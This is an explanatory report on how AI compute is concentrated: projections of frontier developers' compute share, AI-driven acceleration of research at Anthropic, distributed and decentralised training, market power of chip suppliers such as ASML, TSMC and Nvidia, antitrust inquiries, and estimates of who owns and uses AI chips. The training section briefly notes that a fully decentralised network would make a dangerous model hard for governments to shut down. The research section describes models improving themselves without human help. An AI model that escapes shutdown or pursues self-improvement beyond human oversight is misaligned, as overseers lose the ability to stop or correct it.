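If demand keeps growing, the leading developers may run into a shortage of chips before they run out of customers. Epoch AI illustrated this in May 2026 with a simple calculation. Suppose two developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, together use 20% of the world's AI compute. They quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Each year their share grows by a factor of 4/3:

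share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it doubles in 2.4 years. After five years it reaches 84%, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. The same assumptions determine how fast everyone else's compute can grow.

| Year | Two developers' share | Growth in everyone else's compute that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4 times |
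| 4 | 63% | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3 times |

In the sixth year the two developers would need 112% of the world's compute, so the trend has to end before then. Epoch AI calls the illustration naïve. The growth rates come from only a year or two of data, and cloud companies have already promised much of the remaining compute to other customers under long-term contracts. The two leaders can buy out some of these customers, as Anthropic did when it rented xAI's Colossus 1, but that may get expensive. Epoch AI also notes that if four or five frontier developers grew this fast, they would use up the remaining compute sooner.

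Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, their own compute can grow only about as fast as the total supply. To keep quadrupling it, they would need worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double every year, even as chips improve in value for money. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the whole economy. A slowdown would not stop progress, because developers could still buy better chips and train new models on the ones they had.

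Using 84% of the world's compute would not make the two developers a single dominant power, because they compete with each other and rent most of their machines from companies that could in principle refuse to renew the contracts. But they could outbid almost anyone else for chips, and both answer to the US government.

### When AI does the research

A lead in compute could also grow through the research it makes possible. Korinek and Vipra describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the developer with the best internal model makes the fastest progress on the next one. That developer pulls further ahead unless new advances become harder too quickly. In the extreme case, a model improves itself without human help, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Compute matters to this loop because a developer with more chips can run more copies of its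 model as researchers.

Faster research can widen the gap in capability between a leader and a rival without lengthening the lead in time. Suppose a rival is six months behind, and any developer whose models reach a certain level works twice as fast from then on. The leader speeds up first, but the rival reaches the same level six months later and speeds up too, so it stays six months behind. Six months of work now produces as much progress as a year did before, so the gap in capability has doubled. The lead in time also grows if the leader has more chips for its AI researchers or keeps their discoveries secret.

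AI systems already do a substantial part of this research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which models must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public should be able to track how much AI research is done by AI. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Claude examined how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator graded AI's role on a six-level scale. By this estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude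 at least collaborated on over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

Such a rapid rise should be taken seriously, but Claude graded its own contribution, and the share of work it leads does not measure how much faster the research goes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines speed directly. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It takes no payment from AI companies for this work, though they give it access and free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). For the assessment, its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff.

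METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the pace would have risen by only a fifth without AI assistance. The estimated overall acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmarks used, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models.

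The usual reply to the feedback argument is that research also requires experiments, which need chips and which researchers have to wait for. If half the time on a project goes to researchers' own work and half to waiting, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace.

Estimates of this limit differ widely. Anthropic suggested that doubling overall progress would require about a 40-fold gain in staff productivity, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that a fivefold speed-up in researchers' work would be enough. In the waiting-time example, Redwood's figure would be right if researchers' own work took 62.5% of the project, and Anthropic's if it took 51%. A small disagreement about how long experiments take can therefore produce an eightfold disagreement about the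 speed-up needed. METR's finding fits Redwood's guess better, since few people think Anthropic's researchers already work 40 times as fast. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred from an eightfold rise in code output only that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher achieves, and some colleagues dispute even that.

People's attention is another limit. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. METR nevertheless found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders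 cannot easily check this finding.

If AI makes research labour cheap, research will be limited by the number of experiments a developer can run, which favours the developer with the most compute. A chip shortage would slow that developer down, but it would not help a rival with even fewer chips. In Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, compute is the only limit on the pace of progress. Chip makers, and governments that can stop their deliveries, would then have more power over the leading developer than they do now.

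### Training across many sites

Compute might be harder to control if developers did not have to gather it in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways to spread out a training run. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates data centres in several places. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute chips without a central organisation in charge.

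Both rely on data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data. From time to time, the sites combine their changes so that all the copies match again. Chips normally need extremely fast connections for this, but newer algorithms can cut the communication by a factor of up to about 500, which makes ordinary internet connections usable.

Distributed training mostly helps companies that are already large. The biggest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, and forecasts for 2030 reach 5 gigawatts or more, which few places could supply at a single site. OpenAI and Google have already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres. A company that can combine five one-gigawatt sites does not need a country that can supply all the power in one place, so energy-rich hosts lose bargaining power to developers.

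Decentralised training has more potential to reduce concentration, but it started far behind centralised training. By 2025 the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had trained models of about 10 billion parameters on chips scattered across continents. In one run the sites synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size, though Kryś and colleagues think this may partly reflect the start-ups' focus on proving that the method worked.

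The largest precedent for pooled computing is Folding@home, a volunteer biology project that had about 280,000 graphics processors at its peak. Even if each had been as powerful as an H100, together they would have amounted to 1.4% of the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, slightly less than Colossus 1. Start-ups in pooled computing had raised about $145 million in total, a tiny fraction of the hyperscalers' budgets.

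Kryś and colleagues also have a simpler reason to expect the hyperscalers to keep their lead. Better communication algorithms let a developer use scattered chips but do not reduce the number it needs, and the largest companies can adopt any useful method themselves. Volunteers might do better where they have something the large companies lack, such as private records that they would train on using their own machines but would not hand over.

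A decentralised network could still matter to people who fear exclusion from AI, because no cloud company could cut them off from a model they trained and ran together. It would also make a dangerous model harder to stop. Governments can currently find and shut down the large data centres that run AI at scale, but a fully decentralised network would have no owner they could order to shut it down, and closing any one site would not stop it. No training network was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote, but some of the start-ups were trying to build one.

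## Market evidence on the makers of chips, memory and chip-making machines

A few companies make nearly all AI chips, which even a training network with no owner would need. Each company's power depends on how long its customers would take to replace it, and market share is only a rough measure of that. The OECD study gathers market shares for most steps in the supply chain, though the figures date mainly from 2024 and 2025.

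### Lithography, fabrication, packaging and memory

Lithography machines print circuits with light, and shorter wavelengths can draw finer lines. The latest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that has sold EUV machines. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, make less precise machines that cannot produce advanced AI chips. EUV light is very hard to work with. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine needs a vacuum and mirrors instead of lenses. ASML makes the light by firing a laser at tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. A rival would also need suppliers for these parts, and ASML has bought firms that make its light sources and owns 24.9% of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optics.

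TSMC did over 60% of the world's contract chip-making in 2024, including about 90% for the most advanced chips. A factory for such chips takes years to build, and its engineers must then learn how to reduce defects. If 90% of the chips on TSMC's wafers work but only 60% of a newcomer's do, each working chip costs the newcomer one and a half times as much as it costs TSMC. The newcomer needs large orders to learn how to reduce defects, but few customers will place them at that price. Samsung and Intel are the most likely challengers. Samsung has pursued orders for custom AI chips, and Intel has reportedly begun large-scale production of advanced chips in the United States after a $32 billion investment.

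Moving a finished chip design to another factory means redoing much of the work, because engineers lay out each chip with software that follows the rules of a particular manufacturing process. That software is also a possible chokepoint, since three companies, Cadence, Synopsys and Arm, have more than 60% of the market.

In packaging, the manufacturer mounts the processor and its memory close together on a base with very dense wiring. Specialists such as ASE and Amkor used to do most of this work, but the OECD finds that TSMC, Samsung and Intel increasingly do it themselves for advanced chips. Few public figures on market share exist for this step. Epoch AI instead estimates how much of the world's capacity Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use for advanced processors, high-bandwidth memory and TSMC's packaging method, CoWoS. A designer needs all three, so the scarcest one sets the limit:

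finished chips = the smallest of (processors made, chips there is memory for, chips there is packaging for)

A designer with a million processors, enough memory for 800,000 chips and enough packaging for 600,000 can ship only 600,000 chips. A company that books most of the scarcest input can therefore limit its rivals' output even when the other two inputs are plentiful.

SK Hynix had just over half of the market for high-bandwidth memory in 2025, and Samsung and Micron had most of the rest. This memory consists of stacked thin chips joined by thousands of tiny vertical connections, and one bad layer can ruin a stack. Ordinary memory follows industry standards, so buyers can switch between suppliers fairly easily. High-bandwidth memory now changes so quickly that the standards are hard to keep current, and customers such as Nvidia have ordered custom versions. A buyer with a custom design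 takes longer to switch, but there are three experienced suppliers.

Squaring the leader's share gives a minimum for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, because smaller firms can only add to it.

| Step | Leader's share, from the OECD | Date of figure | Minimum index |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 2025 study, older sources | 10,000 |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, 90% | 2024 | 8,100 |
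| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, over 50% | 2025 | 2,500 |
| Graphics processors for AI | Nvidia, over 80% | 2025 | 6,400 |

Even the lowest figure is well above the US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market.

These numbers depend heavily on how one defines the market. A broad definition can hide a serious dependence, because factories that make simpler chips are little help to a customer that needs AI chips. TSMC's share of all contract chip-making would give a minimum index of 3,600. Its share of AI chips alone was 99%, according to its management in 2024, which would give a minimum of 9,801. The 99% figure may exclude chips that Chinese companies make in China.

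A narrow market definition can also exaggerate dependence. Nvidia's 80% share covers only graphics processors (GPUs), the most common kind of AI chip, and excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, which do much the same work.

### Nvidia and its software

Nvidia sells far more AI chips than any other designer. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8%, so for every $100 customers paid, it spent about $25 on making and supplying the products. A company with close competitors would struggle to charge this much.

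Nvidia leads partly because it started early and kept improving its chips. It used to release a new generation every two to four years and now does so every year. If a rival takes three years to match today's chip, Nvidia will have released three more by then. The OECD calls AMD Nvidia's most direct competitor, but says that AMD was slower to focus on GPUs and has struggled to catch up, although it has won a large supply deal with OpenAI. Intel's share is very small.

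Nvidia's CUDA software makes it harder for customers to switch to another company's chips. Programmers use it to divide calculations among the thousands of small processing units on an Nvidia chip. Nvidia and others have spent years writing CUDA libraries for common tasks, and most AI programmers have learned to work with them. To run a program that relies on CUDA on another company's chip, programmers first have to translate it, and it may run slowly until they tune it for the new hardware. France's competition authority warned in 2024 that the industry had become dependent on CUDA. Several groups have tried to build an open alternative, but CUDA remains the standard.

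This lock-in is much stronger for small customers. Suppose a rival's chips cost 30% less than Nvidia's, and a customer would have to spend $5 million to adapt its software. A company with a $10 million chip budget would save only $3 million on chips, so it should stay with Nvidia. A hyperscaler with a $10 billion budget would save $3 billion. Even if adapting its software cost a hundred times as much, or $500 million, it would gain $2.5 billion by switching. The cost of adapting software may fall for all customers as AI systems take over more programming.

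### Scarce chips and money for customers

A seller of scarce goods can choose its customers as well as its prices. In November 2025, Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (Nvidia, 2025). A cloud company that gets the newest chips three months before a competitor can sign up customers while the competitor waits, so Nvidia's delivery decisions can affect which cloud companies succeed.

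Google, Microsoft, Oracle and two much smaller cloud companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, were among the first to receive Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The early deliveries to CoreWeave and Nebius are consistent with a policy of building up small clouds, though the two companies may just have had their buildings ready. Nvidia's supply commitments rose to $390 billion from $279 billion, according to the same summary. Large advance orders help Nvidia meet demand, and they leave less factory capacity and memory for its rivals.

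Nvidia also helps finance its customers. It has invested in CoreWeave and promised that, until 2032, it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. In August 2026 it secured commitments from large financial companies for a $500 billion pool to fund AI infrastructure. *AI infrastructure rises from niche to global asset class* (Khan, 2026) reports Huang as saying that he had called six of these companies and none had turned him down.

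Nvidia's financial support can tie a customer to its chips even when another chip is cheaper. Suppose a small cloud company borrows $1 billion for chips and repays it after four years. Lenders worry that the company will fail, so they ask for 12% interest. If Nvidia promises to buy any unsold capacity, the lenders might accept 8%, which saves the company $40 million a year, or $160 million over the loan. A chip designer that cannot offer a similar guarantee would have to cut its price by about 16% to compete.

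The arrangement carries a risk for Nvidia. If customers stopped renting GPUs, Nvidia would sell fewer chips and, under its guarantees, have to pay for CoreWeave's idle ones in the same year. Nvidia's sales figures are also a less reliable sign of demand when it has helped to fund the buyers.

Nvidia has a good reason to take this risk because it wants to avoid relying on a few very large customers. Sales to hyperscalers were $60.1 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or 56% of its data-centre revenue. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses were $47.5 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. The two groups' growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share was about 69% a year earlier. Nvidia's customers are therefore becoming more varied, partly with Nvidia's help.

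### Antitrust investigations

The US Department of Justice is investigating Nvidia's deals, its stakes in other companies and the way it sells chips, including whether it pressured buyers. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reports that the inquiry began under President Biden and was still under way at the end of October 2026. In France, LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) suggests that the schemes that help smaller clouds buy chips could themselves lead to an antitrust case.

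The department is also looking at two acquisitions, or near-acquisitions. In December 2025, Nvidia paid about $20 billion to license technology from Groq, a designer of inference chips, and hired its founder and several other executives. Because Nvidia did not buy the company, it did not have to submit the deal for merger review. Investigators have sent Nvidia a formal request for information and want to know whether it structured the deal this way to avoid that review. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, explains that the case may be hard to prove because the main test in antitrust law is whether control of a company has changed hands. Groq still exists and can license its technology to others, but it may be a much weaker competitor without the people who left. The department could seek fines but will probably not undo the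 deal. The OECD had warned about deals in which a dominant company hires a young rival's staff and merger rules do not apply.

The other deal is Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models and data. Nvidia agreed to the purchase in September 2026, expects to complete it in the first half of 2027, and has promised to keep the site open. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that officials are asking whether Nvidia could use the site to hurt rivals. Nvidia might, for example, make models easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's. Nvidia already leads in hardware, and the purchase would also make it an intermediary between model developers and users. Its control would be limited because developers can publish their models elsewhere and users keep the copies they have downloaded.

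French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 and later opened an antitrust investigation into the company itself. In July 2026 the official in charge said the investigation was nearly over but gave no date for a decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

In early December 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had found no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or Huang, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 5.5%. His statement was about possible crimes, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Rise More Than 5.5%* (2026). УНН's *США проводят расследование в отношении компании Nvidia* (2026) reports that the department is still examining the company's business and partnerships. None of these inquiries has yet forced Nvidia to change how it sells chips.

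### Customers that design their own chips

Nvidia's largest customers may restrain it sooner than the authorities do. Two unnamed buyers accounted for 39% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025, up from 25% for the top two a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). Some direct buyers assemble servers for other companies, so these two may not have been the final owners of the chips. Still, a company that gets so much of its revenue from a few buyers has to take their wishes seriously, especially if they can make substitutes for its chips.

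Google and Amazon develop their own AI chips. Google designs its TPUs with Broadcom, an American chip company that turns a customer's plans into a product and arranges its manufacture. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, designs Trainium with help from firms such as Marvell and Alchip. Meta and Microsoft also have chip programmes, but Epoch AI says they produce far fewer chips.

These custom chips have become a serious alternative. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs doubled in a single quarter, from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 2 million in the third quarter of 2026. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the average chip became about 21% more powerful. Two million H100-equivalents is a tenth of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Google probably cannot sustain this pace, since doubling every quarter would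 mean a 16-fold increase each year. The estimate relies on peak speeds, which Epoch AI considers a better guide to training than to inference.

When the OECD did its study, the large technology companies mostly offered their custom chips only through their own clouds. Google has since begun to sell complete TPU systems to others. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, names Meta as a large customer and says that Anthropic wanted at least a million TPUs. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that Anthropic later arranged to use about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027. That capacity is nearly twice OpenAI's total data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI now also has its own chip, which Broadcom has started to ship.

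SemiAnalysis argues that TPUs are so much cheaper to run that a customer can benefit before using one. Presumably, threatening to buy TPUs is enough to get a better price from Nvidia.

Broadcom's chief executive said that Google's latest inference chip, the TPU 8i, performs at least as well as Nvidia's Vera Rubin. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but his company's sales support the view that customers want an alternative to Nvidia. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* puts Broadcom's third-quarter AI chip revenue at $16.7 billion, up 221% from a year earlier. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was still more than six times as large in a slightly later quarter. That ratio probably exaggerates Nvidia's lead in computing power, since Nvidia's prices include a very high margin.

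Broadcom has also copied Nvidia's approach to financing. With the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, it plans to enable more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion is for a one-gigawatt project for Anthropic. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, more than Nvidia's funding pool. Generous financing therefore does not keep out competitors that can find equally rich backers.

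Custom chips reduce hyperscalers' dependence on Nvidia far more than their dependence on TSMC and the memory makers, which also supply Google and Amazon. When a hyperscaler replaces an Nvidia chip with its own, TSMC usually manufactures the replacement, so it keeps the business that Nvidia loses.

In China, Huawei's AI chips are a substitute for Nvidia's. The OECD cites an estimate that Huawei had 28% of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025 and Nvidia 54%. Nvidia's share is surely out of date, because the company assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China in its forecast for the quarter to January 2027. Huawei has customers who can no longer easily buy from its strongest competitor, but US restrictions also prevent TSMC from making Huawei's chips, so production limits Huawei more than demand does.

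### How much each company could demand

A threat to stop selling is strong if the target cannot soon find a substitute, loses a lot in the meantime and cannot retaliate, and if the seller loses little. By these criteria, Nvidia could make a strong threat against small buyers. A small cloud company depends on Nvidia's CUDA software, designs no chips of its own and may owe its loans to Nvidia's support. In a shortage, Nvidia would also lose almost nothing by dropping it. If customers want 1.5 million chips and Nvidia can supply only a million, it can refuse to sell 10,000 to one company and sell them to another.

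The hyperscalers are much harder for Nvidia to threaten. If Nvidia stopped supplying all of them at once, it would put $60.1 billion of revenue a quarter at risk and could not quickly find other buyers with enough electricity and buildings for the chips. Google and Amazon would expand their own chip programmes. Nvidia normally cannot switch off chips it has already sold, so its customers' growth would suffer before their existing services did. Nvidia can charge these companies high prices, but it probably cannot dictate what they do with AI.

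TSMC has a stronger position because its customers have nowhere else to take most of their orders. Epoch AI's projection assumed that the world's AI compute would triple every year. At that rate, a year without new chips would leave the world with a third of the compute it expected. In a shortage, TSMC, like Nvidia, could drop one customer and lose little, because another chip designer would take the factory slots. But refusing every customer would destroy TSMC's own most advanced business. American companies could also retaliate by withholding design software, and ASML could stop servicing the machines it has sold to TSMC. TSMC therefore has more power when it favours one customer over another than when it makes a demand of the whole industry.

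ASML's customers would need the longest to find a substitute, but losing access to new machines would harm them slowly. If chip makers planned to increase their EUV capacity by 20% in a year and ASML delivered nothing, they would end the year with 17% less capacity than planned, and their existing machines would still work. ASML could hurt them faster by withholding spare parts and engineers. But it has only a handful of EUV customers, so cutting off even one would lose it a large part of its income, unless the others bought the machines instead. ASML also relies on Zeiss in Germany for mirrors and on its own American subsidiary for light sources, and either country's government could block exports of those parts to the Netherlands.

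## Estimates of which companies own and use AI chips

A buyer's ability to resist Nvidia or TSMC depends partly on how much compute it already has, but few buyers publish that figure. Epoch AI estimates each buyer's compute from chip designers' sales, buyers' accounts and evidence about large data centres.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI starts with each designer's chip revenue. If a designer made $35 billion from chips priced at $35,000 each, it sold a million of them. Epoch AI then converts that number into H100-equivalents.

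Dividing the chips among buyers is harder. Google and Amazon kept nearly all the chips they designed until at least the end of 2025, but Nvidia sells to everyone. It tells investors that large cloud companies account for a certain share of its data-centre revenue, usually about half, but doesn't give a figure for each company. Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates of how Nvidia's sales are split. For example, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, and the research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 Nvidia chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000.

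Epoch AI then checked the split against the companies' capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. Analysts had put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales at about 11%. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's products would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than before, even though AI was driving that spending up. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

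Hyperscalers also pay perhaps 5 to 10% less than smaller clouds, so their money buys more chips. If they account for half of sales and get a discount of d, the correction is:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − 0.5 × d) ÷ (1 − d)

A 10% discount gives 0.95 ÷ 0.90, so Epoch AI would raise the hyperscalers' chip counts by about 6%.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips CoreWeave, the largest specialist AI cloud, has from the company's reported power capacity. CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or about 1,470 watts per GPU. In 2025 it reported only megawatts, which Epoch AI converted into GPUs, allowing for the higher power needs of newer models. At typical rental prices, the estimated fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion, which suggests that the method works well when a company discloses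 this much.

Because most of the inputs are uncertain, Epoch AI runs thousands of simulations. Each one picks a value for every input from a plausible range and calculates how many chips each company owns. The median result is the headline estimate, and the published range contains 90% of the results. The range covers only the uncertainty that the researchers built in, so the true figure could lie outside it if, for example, the analysts all misjudged Microsoft in the same way.

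### Who owns the chips

The five largest hyperscalers held a 71% share at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI has separate estimates for Google and Meta, and for two large owners outside the five.

| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 11.5% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | 6.9 million | 34.5% |
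| CoreWeave | 0.9 million | 4% |
| xAI | 0.6 million | 3% |
| Everyone else | 4.4 million | 22% |

These figures are approximate. Epoch AI has also described the five companies' share as "about two-thirds", up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Both sets of figures show a modest rise.

The combined share of Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle is enough to put limits on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It is lowest if the three are equal, at 11.5% each, and every owner outside the five is tiny:

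25² + 4 × 11.5² = 625 + 529 = 1,154

The index reaches its highest plausible value, about 1,550, if one of the three is as big as Google and the smallest is no bigger than CoreWeave. The three would then have shares of about 25%, 5.2% and 4.3%, and the five hyperscalers would contribute about 1,430 to the index. The remaining owners would add at most about 125 if none of them owns more than CoreWeave. The lower half of the range is more likely, because Microsoft's share of all AI compute is probably nearer 15% than 25%. Microsoft accounts for about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre sales and designs few chips of its own.

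Ownership is therefore moderately concentrated by US standards, equivalent to between six and nine owners of equal size. Google's share could be anywhere from 21 to 29%, but the lower limit of the concentration index stays between about 1,070 and 1,290 across that range. Fabrication of the most advanced chips is far more concentrated, with an index of at least 8,100. Developers can approach several other cloud companies if one turns them away, but chip designers have almost no alternative to TSMC.

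However, the index overstates how many choices the developer has, because Meta had no cloud business in 2025 and Google keeps about half of its AI compute for itself.

The last row of the table is the least certain. Dozens of smaller AI clouds probably own most of its Nvidia chips. Some of the chips belong to "sovereign AI" projects, which governments promote but companies usually own. These projects brought Nvidia 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Smugglers may have moved some of the other chips to China.

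Ownership can be hard to determine. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, xAI's newer data centre in Memphis, but Epoch AI attributes all of it to xAI. At Stargate Abilene in Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl have the site, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Companies also borrow against their chips, so a lender could have a claim on hardware listed under a hyperscaler's name.

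Epoch AI's ownership series stops at the end of 2025 because the figures for early 2026 were not final when it did the analysis. The hyperscalers' share may well have stopped rising since then, though the evidence is mixed. Google is making many more TPUs, which would raise the share if Google kept them, but Anthropic has ordered $21 billion worth for itself. Epoch AI expected Anthropic to take about 600,000 TPUs in 2026, or 10 to 20% of the year's output. Nvidia's sales to other customers also grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers in the quarter to January 2026.

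### Who uses them

Many of the chips that companies owned at the end of 2025 were not yet running. Designers record a sale when they deliver a chip, often to a firm that still has to build it into a server. The buyer then needs weeks or months to install it. If the whole process takes three months, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then were in operation, or 12 million if it takes six months.

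Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch estimated the compute available to the five frontier developers it believes had the most.

| Developer, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
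| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | 4% |

Together the five developers had about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total in operation. If a longer installation delay meant that only 12 million were in operation, their share would be 51%, but the delay would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, because their parent companies would have had fewer chips installed. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

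OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable ones because the company disclosed its power capacity, 1.9 gigawatts. To convert that capacity into chips, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's cloud suppliers bought the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers. For example, if Nvidia sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip in a year, a developer that added 100 megawatts that year would have 40,000 of each, with the first using 60 megawatts and the second 40. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

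The estimate for Anthropic is weaker. It relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, and OpenAI has an interest in making a rival look small. About half of that capacity probably consisted of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which do roughly a quarter less arithmetic per watt than the rest of Anthropic's fleet. The memo's figure would give Anthropic about 74% of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Project Rainier, Amazon's campus in Indiana, alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total of around a million is believable.

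OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of this. DeepMind mostly uses chips that its parent owns, but Google's 5 million H100-equivalents shrink considerably before they reach it. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of them were running, or 3.4 million. Google's finance chief said that around half of its machine-learning compute went to Google Cloud. Part of that half still counts as DeepMind's, because it runs Gemini for business customers, and Epoch AI guesses that this part was 35%. It guesses that DeepMind also accounted for 57% of the half that Google kept for itself, where it competed with advertising, search and other products:

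DeepMind's share = 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

DeepMind's 46% share of 3.4 million is about 1.6 million. The estimate depends heavily on the two guesses, and Epoch AI thinks the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research used 40% of Google's compute. With half going to Google Cloud, that would leave 10% for advertising, consumer Gemini and Google's other AI work, which seems too little.

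Being owned by Google still gives DeepMind an advantage over OpenAI. Google could in principle double DeepMind's compute by reassigning chips it already owns, but it would have to break contracts with cloud customers or weaken the products that earn most of its money.

Meta faces a similar choice. It uses perhaps half of its operating chips to decide which posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram, a very profitable business, and its AI laboratory uses the rest. Smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and firms working on video, robotics and biology use much of the compute that the five leading laboratories do not.

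As a result, use is less concentrated than ownership. The five developers' shares contribute about 330 to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of users. Even if all the remaining compute were divided among users as large as OpenAI, the index would be only about 1,000. These figures count Google's and Meta's laboratories separately from their parents' other businesses, and treat each developer as controlling the machines it uses, even though others own most of those machines.

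The estimates also treat sales through other companies' clouds inconsistently. Anthropic pays for the computing when Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, so Epoch AI includes that computing, which makes up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. Microsoft pays for the computing when it sells access to OpenAI's models, so Epoch AI leaves it out. Including it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about a quarter.

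### Growth in 2026

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has slowed more recently. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips rose roughly sixfold in 2023 but has risen only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and the stock cannot keep growing faster than sales. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the stock, measured by peak speed, grew 2.6-fold over the latest year.

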